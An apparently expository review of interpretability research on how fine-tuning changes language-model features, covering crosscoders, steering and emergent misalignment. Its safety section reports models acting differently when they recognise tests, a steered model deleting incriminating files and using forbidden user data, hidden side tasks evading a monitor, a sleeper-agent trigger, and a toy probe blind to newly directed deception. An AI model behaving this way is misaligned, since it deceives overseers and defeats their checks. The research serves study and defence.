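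$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

On a set of school maths problems, for example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the RL-trained model 97.2%, so the hybrid closed about 94% of the gap between the other two. The table shows averages over three sets of maths problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a family of models trained by RL directly from a base model.

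| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 95% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 81% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 68% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill | distillation | −2% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill | distillation | −3% | 15% |
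| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill | distillation | 19% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | distillation | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | distillation, then RL | 20% | 24% |

Recovery averages about 76% for the RL models. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for the distilled models, which matches two of the three problem sets, but the average over all three is about 8%. They conclude that RL mainly changes when a model uses reasoning steps it already has, whereas distillation also changes the steps themselves. Recovery is higher for the larger distilled pairs, perhaps because larger base models can already use more of the teacher's methods.

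Unlike Shi and colleagues, they ran several controls on two of the RL pairs. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two problem sets. Choosing the type of step at random cut this to 20–28%. Replacing the trained directions with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random tokens recovered 28% of the gap for the large pair and none for the small one. The hybrid's performance therefore depends on which directions it uses and when it uses them.

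Even so, the experiment doesn't quite show that the base model had these directions as features, because training searched for any vectors that would make the base model produce the right words. As with other steering results, it shows only that the later layers already responded to the directions before fine-tuning. That response is an important part of the skill but not all of it.

Learning when to use a reasoning step could also involve new features. The hybrid gets its timing from a complete reasoning model, which processes every token and may compute much of the solution. A direction that represents "this calculation has probably gone wrong" could be new in that model, even if the backtracking it triggers already existed in the base model. The result suggests that RL re-triggers existing reasoning steps, but it doesn't show how the model computes the trigger.

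Some of the recovered gap may have little to do with reasoning. On the school maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored no better than the 7-billion one and below the 14-billion one. Something other than ability, such as how it presents or ends an answer, probably held the largest model back, and steering could fix that fairly easily.

Surface words may also help. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple wording changes substantially improved benchmark results. A good control would be a hybrid that copies the reasoning model's token at some of the disagreements and uses no steering. If a few words such as "Wait" recovered as much of the gap as steering does, the base model could evidently reason once its own text prompted it to, and the trained directions might do little more than produce those words.

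The difference between RL and distillation is also uncertain, because the RL and distilled models came from different developers, and Venhoff and colleagues admit that their optimisation may work less well for distilled models. The pairs with Qwen2.5-32B are the most comparable, since they share a base model and reach almost the same accuracy. RL is still far ahead there, at 68% compared with 20%. Shi and colleagues controlled the problems and the base model but used a weaker test of features. Both studies found that RL changes less than distillation does, and because their flaws differ, together they make that conclusion more believable than either would alone.

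### More RL on a model that already reasons

Minder and colleagues studied the effects of RL with a BatchTopK crosscoder, which avoids the worst problems of the L1 penalty. They compared DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B with a version that Nvidia had trained further with a long period of RL, using equal amounts of chat text and maths reasoning. No latent was exclusive to the later model when classified by norm, but that criterion can miss the effects of narrow training, so the Latent Scaling results are more informative. The table gives the number of latents whose two ratios both fall below each limit. A lower ratio means the earlier model contains less of the latent's direction.

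| Training between the two models | Below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training, Gemma 2 2B | 301 | 979 | 2,035 |
| Medical training, Gemma 2 2B chat | 13 | 55 | 158 |
| Further RL, distilled Qwen 1.5B | 0 | 2 | 22 |

RL changed the model's features the least by far. The pairs used different models and different amounts of training, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but it is consistent with the view that RL mostly adjusts what is already in the model.

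This pair can't show what RL does to a base model. Distillation had already taught the earlier model to write long reasoning, express self-doubt and check its results, so the extra RL had little need to create features for these behaviours. Open-Reasoner-Zero would be a better subject because it was trained with RL directly from a base model. Researchers could apply the BatchTopK crosscoder and Latent Scaling to it, using text that the RL model wrote itself, and do the same for a distilled model from the same base. They could then steer the base model with each candidate direction and search its activations on ordinary proofs, forum arguments and corrected homework. A self-doubt direction would be an old feature if it already represents self-doubt in the base model when a student on a forum notices a mistake, even if the reasoning model writes "Wait" more often.

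## How much of the change the new features account for

The BatchTopK crosscoder found 134 chat-only latents in Gemma's chat version and none in a reasoning model after further RL. These counts don't measure how much of the change in behaviour comes from new features. For that, researchers have to add or remove the candidate features and see how much the model's behaviour changes. Such experiments suggest that a small part of the dictionary accounts for a large part of the change, but they don't distinguish new directions from existing ones with new triggers.

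### Why a count is a poor measure of size

The number of latents that account for a change depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Kassem and colleagues usually found one or two latents that controlled a narrowly trained behaviour. When they enlarged the dictionary from about 18,000 latents to about 114,000, they found around six, each of which could steer the model. The larger dictionary had divided the same change more finely. Giving the count as a share of the dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because some latents never activate. These dead latents made up between 8% and 64% of Kassem and colleagues' dictionaries, depending on the model and its training.

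The threshold matters at least as much, as Minder and colleagues' Latent Scaling counts for Gemma showed. The layer and the text also affect the count. Most comparisons examine a single middle layer, but summing the counts across all layers would be no better, because a feature that persists through ten layers would be counted ten times. A crosscoder is also unlikely to learn a feature that its training text never activates.

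### What to measure instead

One alternative is to measure how much of the change in activations the candidate features explain. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_t = \mathbf{x}_t^{C}-\mathbf{x}_t^{B}$ be the difference between the two models on token $t$, $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ its average, and $\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_t$ the difference that the candidates predict. The share of variance explained is

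$$1 - \frac{\sum_t\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_t-\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_t\|^2}{\sum_t\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_t-\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\|^2}.$$

Explained variance of the activation difference doesn't depend directly on how many latents contribute, but it treats all directions as equally important. Later layers may respond strongly to a small change in one direction and not at all to a large change in another. Kassem and colleagues' results show that explained variance can be misleading, although they measured it for the activations themselves and not for the difference. On Llama models trained on harmful advice, an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents explained about 82% of the variance and their Delta-Crosscoder about 80%, but only the Delta-Crosscoder yielded a latent that could steer the misalignment.

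A more direct measure is the share of behaviour recovered. Researchers can add the candidate features to the base model, or remove them from the fine-tuned one, and measure how far its output moves towards the other model's. Adding and removing can give very different results. If either of two features is enough to cause a refusal, adding one to the base model produces the refusal, but removing only one from the fine-tuned model changes nothing.

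The rank of the weight change $W'-W$ limits how many directions the change can write along, but not how strongly it writes. Later layers can also spread the effect of a rank-one change to many other directions, so low rank doesn't imply a small change in activations or behaviour.

### Adding chat latents to the base model

Minder and colleagues measured behaviour recovered at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They ran the base and chat models on the same conversation, took the base model's activation, and added the chat contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents:

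$$\mathbf{x}_S = \mathbf{x}^{B} + \sum_{i\in S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{C}.$$

They then passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. If the chosen latents supply what the base activation lacks, this hybrid should predict the next token much as the chat model does.

To compare the two predictions, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the hybrid gives token $w$ the probability $p(w)$ and the chat model gives it $q(w)$, the divergence is

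$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose an answer can only begin with "Sure" or "Sorry", and the chat model chooses "Sure" 10% of the time. Without any added latents, the hybrid chooses it 70% of the time, which gives a divergence of $0.7\ln 7 + 0.3\ln\frac{1}{3} \approx 1.03$. If adding latents lowers this probability to 50%, the divergence falls to 0.51, so the latents have closed about half of the gap. However, the probability has moved only a third of the way from 70% to 10%, so the share of the KL gap closed can overstate how effective the latents are.

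The researchers used 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the answers. Replacing the contributions of *all* the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over tokens 2 to 10, the first nine they scored. The gap was more than three times as large over these early tokens, probably because the base model can continue an answer fairly well once it has the beginning. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results, even though they have very different numbers of latents labeled chat-only.

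These percentages include the effect of shared latents, whose directions can also differ between the models. To see whether chat-specific latents matter more, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half. Over the first nine tokens, the more chat-specific half, 1,588 latents or about 2% of the dictionary, closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. But at most 134 of those 1,588 latents are chat-only, so the 50% isn't a measure of new features even by the crosscoder's own criterion.

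The 6% may be too low. As written, the formula adds a latent's full chat contribution without subtracting what the base activation already contains, so it would overshoot for latents that are partly present in the base model. But the researchers' description of the test with all latents implies this subtraction, so the formula may only be a simplification.

In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest relative norms did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same latents by Latent Scaling, the top half did nearly as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder's top half. This is good evidence that Latent Scaling finds latents that affect behaviour.

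They also tested the template tokens by inserting the chat model's complete activations at those tokens and leaving the base activations everywhere else. The remaining divergence was 0.507 over the first nine tokens and 0.239 over whole answers, equal to or slightly lower than with the more chat-specific group. That group closed half of the gap over the first nine tokens, so the original gap there must have been about 1 or slightly more, and the template tokens also closed about half of it. By the same rough reasoning, they closed about a third or less of the gap over whole answers. A few positions evidently have a large influence on how an answer begins, but their activations contain everything the chat model represents there, including old features that attention has copied from the user's request.

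All of these tests measure how well the hybrid predicts text that already exists. They don't show whether it would write a good answer by itself, because a small error in an early token could lead it to continue quite differently.

### What the reconstruction error leaves open

Minder and colleagues also kept the base model's reconstruction and replaced only its error with the chat model's,

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{error}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{B} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{C}.$$

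Over whole answers, this closed slightly more of the gap than replacing all the latents did, but over the first nine tokens it closed less than half as much. The dictionary therefore captures how the chat model begins an answer much better than how it continues.

The two shares for whole answers add up to more than 100%, which isn't a mistake. In the example with "Sure" and "Sorry", suppose the latents and the error each lower the probability of "Sure" by 30 percentage points. Either one alone takes it from 70% to 40% and closes about 70% of the KL gap, and together they close all of it. So the 59% for the latents doesn't mean that the error accounts for the other 41%.

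Supporters of all three views can claim part of the error. Those who favour creation can point out that BatchTopK is biased towards shared latents, so the dictionary might omit a rare new feature. Those who favour reuse can reply that the error also contains old features that the dictionary never learned, and that fine-tuning may have strengthened or re-triggered these. If the relative strength of a feature that the crosscoder has learned varies from token to token between the two models, part of the change in that feature can also end up in the error, because the models share one activity value.

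The agnostic view is strongest over whole answers, where the error affects behaviour at least as much as the latents do. But the change in behaviour from replacing one model's error with the other's must come from something that differs between the models. An omitted feature that was identical in both would contribute equally to both errors, so the replacement would not affect it. Dumas and colleagues' difference SAE closed more of the gap than crosscoder latents did, so a better dictionary might describe some of what is now in the error.

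### When one direction is enough

With narrow fine-tuning, researchers can limit the size of the change in advance. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one LoRA adapter, which can add to the model's activations along only one direction. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Misalignment on eight harmless questions rose sharply during training. A rank-32 adapter applied throughout the model gave similar results.

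This shows that a change along one direction is enough to produce broad misalignment, but the direction may not be new. The adapter could be making an existing villain direction active on ordinary questions. The change may also have been large, because the setup multiplied the adapter's output by 256.

Rao and colleagues also found that estimates of this effect can depend on superficial details of the data. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment, and further harmful training no longer brought it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After the researchers matched the lengths of the answers, they could make the model misaligned again.

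Results from rank-one fine-tuning may not hold when fine-tuning can change all the weights. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with low-rank LoRA and with full fine-tuning. LoRA produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and full fine-tuning 0.3%. The change in average activations had a cosine similarity of +0.17 with the misaligned-persona direction after rank-one LoRA, but −0.10 after full fine-tuning.

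Drake and Eberstadt think a low-rank adapter uses the existing persona as a shortcut because it lacks the capacity to learn the narrow task separately. If so, restricting a change to one direction makes reuse more likely, and the result can't show that unrestricted fine-tuning relies on reuse as much. The evidence comes from one model family, and some of the results come from a single training run. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice did produce broad misalignment, so the difference between low-rank and full fine-tuning also depends on the data.

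Ablating the persona direction in a model trained on openly harmful advice cut the misalignment rate from 21% to 10%, so the direction was responsible for about half of the misaligned behaviour. Adding a direction from one model to another that shared only its pre-training had a small effect, with 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering along random directions did not increase it. They think the persona is only part of a more distributed solution when the training data is openly harmful. Training might also compensate for the steering by pushing the model harder towards the persona, which would show once the steering stopped. Either way, the effect of ablating a direction after training doesn't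 predict the effect of steering the model away from it during training.

### Ten narrowly trained models

Kassem and colleagues looked for similarly concentrated changes in their ten model organisms. In each one, they steered with the three non-shared latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. Usually only the highest-ranked latent had a systematic effect.

The models trained on harmful advice had two important latents. Adding one caused misalignment, even in the original model, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned model. Adding the other made the models refuse harmless requests, while subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. A model trained to give hints about the secret word "gold" also had two. One made it more cautious, and the other made it talk in riddles on unrelated prompts, but neither made it reveal the word.

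These results show that a few latents can produce the trained behaviours, but not that they account for all of them. The misalignment latent was better at causing misalignment in the original model than at removing it from the fine-tuned one, which suggests that other features contribute too. Steering was also less specific in one repeat of the experiment, which used a model trained on the false claim that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. When the crosscoder had not been trained on the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model made this claim on unrelated prompts whether the researchers added or subtracted the main latent.

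The recovered directions also overlap little with known ones. In a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the main misalignment latent had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with a separately computed toxic-persona direction. This is about ten times what random directions typically have in 3,584 dimensions, but it leaves 97% of the latent's squared length unexplained. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the latent combines several kinds of misbehaviour. It could also include a new direction, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

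### Traces of the training topic

Some of what these tools find may be a side effect of training on a single topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly trained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the two versions' activations at each of the first five token positions.

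To interpret this average difference, they inserted it into a short prompt that makes the model name a token. Depending on the model, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning topic. Steering with the difference also made a model write text like its fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on false baking advice answered a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe. Given these results and five prompts to each model, a language model identified the general topic or behaviour for 91% of the organisms. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

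The researchers suspected overfitting, because if every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected from overfitting, and got slightly worse in the Gemma model, where control directions had a similar effect.

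Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, even at one unrelated document for every ten training documents. With equal amounts, the language model could reliably identify at most the general topic. But mixing can also weaken the behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared at the smallest ratio, and the model learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

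This is a serious objection to using narrow organisms to estimate how much fine-tuning usually changes. Kassem and colleagues took their organisms from the same four families, so their latents may partly reflect such constant topic signals. The traces are real changes, and the tests show that they affect predictions, but permanently activating an old cake feature would produce the same traces as creating a new one. A count of latents could miss such a change completely, because the crosscoder's offsets can absorb a constant difference.

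### Few features, large effects

The table collects the main estimates, including Nadaf's result for removing a persona subspace after training.

| Study | Model and training | Measure | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base to chat | KL gap closed by all latents | 59% over whole answers, 78% over nine early tokens | Includes shared latents |
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base to chat | KL gap closed by the 1,588 most chat-specific latents | 50% over nine early tokens | At most 134 are chat-only |
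| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5, harmful advice | Misaligned answers before and after ablating one direction | 21% and 10% | The direction may be old |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B, harmful data | Misalignment removed by ablating a persona subspace | 36% | Tests only directions from before the harmful training |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, risky financial advice | Adapter rank that suffices for misalignment | 1 | Rank doesn't measure strength |
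| Kassem and colleagues | Ten narrow organisms | Organisms with a latent that can steer the behaviour | 10 of 10 | Not a share of the behaviour |
| *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* | 33 narrow organisms | Organisms whose general topic or behaviour a language model identified | 91% | May reflect overfitting |

The rows can't be ranked because their figures measure different things. The KL results are about predicting individual tokens, while the misalignment results are judgements of complete answers. Some experiments add features and others remove them. Chat training changes a model in many ways at once, while the organisms have one dominant behaviour. Most importantly, none of the figures isolates directions that carried no usable information before fine-tuning.

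A change that involves few features can still have a large effect. About 2% of Gemma's latents closed half of the early gap, and one direction can make a model broadly misaligned. The small number of chat-only latents is therefore no reason to dismiss them. But a large effect isn't evidence that a feature is new, since re-triggering a single old feature can also have a large effect.

A better estimate would separate the effects of new and shared directions within the same experiment. Researchers could approximate each of Gemma's 134 chat-only directions with a few shared latents, then add the approximation and the remainder to the base model separately. The approximation has to use only a few latents because the tens of thousands of shared directions could together reproduce almost any vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. If the remainders closed much of the gap between the base and chat models,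 and random vectors of the same length did not, new directions would be more likely to account for a substantial part of the change. The hybrid models should also write their own answers, so that the result doesn't depend only on predicting the chat model's text.

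## What the changed features mean for safety

Most of the evidence comes from small open models and from models that researchers trained to misbehave. Since 2025, Anthropic has also compared features in its commercial models before releasing them. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the features that grew most on tests of misbehaviour included several for fake and fictional content, and suppressing some of these made the model misbehave slightly more often. These features had probably existed for some time, which makes monitoring easier because a detector built before fine-tuning can track an old feature but may miss a new one.

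### Features that grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through fine-tuning. They checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots, then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. For each set of prompts, they ranked the latents by how much their average activity over all tokens had risen.

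Several of the sets contained honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as blackmailing someone or falsifying records. Four latents stood out on these. The table gives each one's rank among the latents that rose the most, with a dash if it was outside the top ten.

| Latent | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
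| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The natural interpretation is that the model increasingly represented these scenarios as artificial. The synthetic honeypots give the cleanest evidence because the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, before the model had written anything. On the other sets, they also measured activity on the model's answers, so the latents might partly reflect the model's own remarks about being tested.

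The rankings also include many latents with no obvious connection to tests. The latent that rose most on financial crimes is labelled as sexual role-play, and others in the top tens respond to colons in data files, programming code or Japanese characters. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a latent affects behaviour, as it was for GPT-4o. Hardly anything changed on documents like those used in pre-training, while a lot changed on random chat questions, mostly in latents for the chat format, such as the colon after "Human:".

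Some latents became less active. On honeypots, these included one for mystical and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes these decreases as a sign that the model's alignment really improved. Training on bad advice has roughly the opposite effect on persona features.

The researchers also compared the models without an SAE, using only their logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. They exaggerated the difference between two models by choosing each token from

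$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{amplified}} = \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{new}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{old}}).$$

If the new model gives the word "test" a score of 3 and the old one gives it 1, then setting $\alpha = 1$ raises the score to 5. The amplified model mentioned being in a test more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. This result supports the main finding without relying on the SAE or the labels given to its latents.

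### New features or stronger ones

Anthropic thinks the model could probably already recognise tests near the start of this training, and that this recognition then became more prominent. One piece of evidence is that the latents are active on ordinary text such as false statements and placeholder passages, so they represent something much broader than AI tests. Another is that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to, compared with earlier models.

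On this account, fine-tuning strengthened old features or made them respond to new inputs. A fake-content latent that activates on honeypots resembles the danger latent that activates on a request to pick a lock. Training could easily have linked the fake-content latent to honeypots, because the synthetic honeypots closely resembled scenarios Anthropic had used in training.

The comparison can't show when the features first appeared, though. It starts with an early *fine-tuned* snapshot, so a feature created by the first part of fine-tuning would be present in both models. The SAE also came from a single snapshot, so it had no latents for directions that appeared later.

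Stable reconstruction error is some evidence against large changes of this kind, but an average can hide a rare feature. Suppose a new direction is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 5% of the activation's squared length on those tokens. Even if the SAE misses it completely, the average unexplained share rises by only 0.0005 percentage points. A better check would compare the error on the honeypots, or on the individual tokens that determine what the model does.

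### Suppressing test awareness

To find out whether recognising a test affects behaviour, the researchers steered the final model away from 14 directions. Ten were SAE latents, including the four in the table. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted the model's activation at the end of one prompt from its activation at the end of the other.

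The researchers counted how often the model said it might be in a test and how often it did something misaligned. The table gives both rates without steering, and the highest rate of misaligned actions when any single direction was suppressed.

| Test | Mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, highest with suppression | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
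| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the synthetic honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For most directions, this led to misaligned actions at a rate of 1–5% or not at all. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE latents at the same strength, which reduced mentions of tests by less and led to no misaligned actions. If each random latent was tried on all 100 prompts, there were no misaligned actions in about 1,000 answers, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain a rate of 8 or 9 in 100.

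The control matched the length of the SAE directions but not of the four directions from prompt pairs, which kept their own lengths. A random latent may also have little to do with the scenario, so pushing against it may disturb the answer less. Latents for document formatting or data files, which had also risen on the honeypots, would be a stricter control because they are relevant to the prompt but not to whether it is real.

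In one example, company emails showed that an upcoming scan could expose the model's misconduct and that files could be deleted without leaving a record. The model normally refused to delete anything and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction for being tested, it deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should. This could mean that the model recognised the test without saying so, which would make written remarks a poor measure of test awareness. Anthropic also considers the possibility that this steering somewhat damaged the model's reasoning.

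Longer conversations gave similar results. An auditing model put Sonnet 4.5 through 50 scenarios, and suppressing the fake-content latent increased several kinds of concerning behaviour more than suppressing random latents did. In one scenario, the model was supposed to improve a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the latent suppressed, it trained on the data while noting that this broke the rules. The model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions or go along with a leading scenario, and didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

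Steering along these directions can change the model's behaviour, but they explained little of the variation in its ordinary behaviour. The researchers collected 1,000 unsteered honeypot answers from the early snapshot. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the four latents predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance, and they predicted them even less well from the prompt alone.

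Test awareness therefore seems to explain some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's good results. Even with a test-awareness direction suppressed, the final model did no worse than Sonnet 4, which kept whatever test awareness it had. But suppressing one direction probably leaves some awareness in place, so the true effect could be larger than 8–9%. The early snapshot was more sensitive to the same steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, so later training evidently improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

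### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, reports a similar comparison with a less clear result. Researchers inspected the ten latents that rose most between several snapshots. A latent for narrative storytelling ranked second on the blackmail tests and on tests about framing someone for a crime, and eighth on research sabotage tests. The model may have come to treat the scenarios as stories or role-play, but Anthropic says the significance of the trend is unclear.

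Two latents for prompt injection were among those that rose most on requests to deceive a user. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The model may have learned to refuse requests to deceive users by treating them as attacks, which would be a new use of an existing feature.

The researchers also tracked selected latents on RL transcripts. Latents for deception and test awareness did not become substantially more active during training. This doesn't contradict the Sonnet 4.5 result, because RL transcripts differ from honeypots and a latent can become more active on only one kind of text.

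Another latent, which promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful", rose a lot early in fine-tuning. It was active on tags for tool calls and reasoning, on apparently random image tokens, and on parts of the sentence "I'm Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic". Like the template-token latents in Gemma, it mixes formatting and identity, so it is a better candidate for a new feature than the fiction latents. To settle the question, researchers would need to check whether the same direction represents loyalty in the base model, for instance in stories about dogs or knights.

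A single latent can be a misleading measure of safety, because what its activity implies about behaviour can change even if its meaning stays the same. On the blackmail tests, a latent for refusing harmful or manipulative instructions had the fifth-largest drop. A developer who used it as a sign of good behaviour would have concluded that the model was getting worse, yet Anthropic's broader tests found less misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.5 than in any other recent leading model. Perhaps a model that treats the scenario as a story has less to refuse.

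Opus 4.5 also shows that a model can mention tests less often without getting worse at recognising them. The UK AI Security Institute compared an early version of it with Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning turned on, Opus 4.5 mentioned a test in 17.1% of its answers, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5, but it was 2–3% more accurate at telling tests from real use when asked. Developers who monitor only what the model writes could mistake the drop in mentions for a decline in test awareness.

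The pattern had changed again by June 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned tests significantly more than its predecessors, in about 6% of audit transcripts, usually in the most extreme scenarios. Its internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. A detector could use this information, but finding it in the finished model doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

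Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 followed in September 2026 and Haiku 5.5 in October. In its public summaries of these models, Anthropic (2026) describes tests of whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor noticing. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded. When the reasoning was hidden, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. These behavioural results don't concern features directly, but they show why a detector that reads activations would be valuable, since it could still work if the written reasoning were missing or misleading.

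### Planted behaviours and unknown ones

Nobody knows the full list of changes that an audit of a commercial model should find. An audit is easier to judge when the main difference is known, as it was when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a sleeper agent with a helpful-only model. About 90% of the crosscoder's exclusive latents concerned the trigger tag or the planted phrase, so it did find that difference.

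The 90% figure measures how many of the reported latents were relevant, not how much of the behaviour the crosscoder found. If it had learned 20 exclusive latents and 18 were about the tag or the phrase, it would score 90% even if it had missed another important part of the mechanism. The test also depended on text that included the deployment tag, because a latent can't respond to the tag unless it appears. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger might never include it. A real hidden behaviour would probably also be less conspicuous than a repeated phrase.

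Jiralerspong and Bricken designed their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model, to find differences that nobody has thought to look for. They used it on pairs of models from different developers. When they compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, they found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing the Qwen feature made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it produced propaganda. Across 30 prompts, each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other.

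Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features like these, but not a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Suppressing it made the model try to reproduce song lyrics, although it mostly invented them. The copyright feature demonstrates the method's value for safety better than the political features do, because an ordinary test suite might not have included copyright.

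Most of the exclusive features the method found had no meaningful connection with behaviour, so the researchers recommend the method only as a first screening. The results also depend somewhat on chance. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features about Taiwan or Hong Kong in only two or three.

An exclusive feature may also have existed before fine-tuning. Llama and Qwen differed in both pre-training data and fine-tuning, and either could have produced the difference. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) says of exclusive features that the method "does not determine their origin", and that they could come from a deliberate choice or be an accident of the data. Anthropic found a similar Communist Party feature in a DeepSeek model that was fine-tuned from Qwen3 8B. Shared pre-training or similar fine-tuning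 could explain this.

The obvious next step would be to compare each model with the Qwen base model, but the method had trouble with this kind of comparison. In early experiments with base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", matching sets of exclusive latents in both models that earlier crosscoders had also produced. So this crosscoder has worked best on pairs of models where an exclusive feature provides the least evidence about fine-tuning.

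### What a fixed detector catches

Suppose a developer wants to detect deception and builds a probe before fine-tuning. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activation,

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x},$$

and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. In a three-dimensional toy model, let deception have the direction $(1,0,0)$ and politeness $(0,1,0)$, with the third coordinate unused. A passage about a con artist produces the activation $(2,0,0)$. The developer trains the probe on such passages, gets $\mathbf{w} = (1,0,0)$ and sets the threshold at 1.5.

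Suppose fine-tuning accidentally teaches the model to deceive its users politely. To make the example more realistic, assume the probe's readings are normally distributed across answers, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Readings for honest answers average zero, so about 0.1% of honest answers cause a false alarm. The table gives the share of deceptive answers that the probe catches.

| What fine-tuning did to deception | Average activation | Average reading | Deceptive answers caught |
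|---|---|---|---|
| Re-triggered it | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 84% |
| Turned it by 37 degrees | (1.6, 1, 1.2) | 1.6 | 58% |
| Turned it by 53 degrees | (1.2, 1, 1.6) | 1.2 | 27% |
| Gave it a new direction | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 0.1% |

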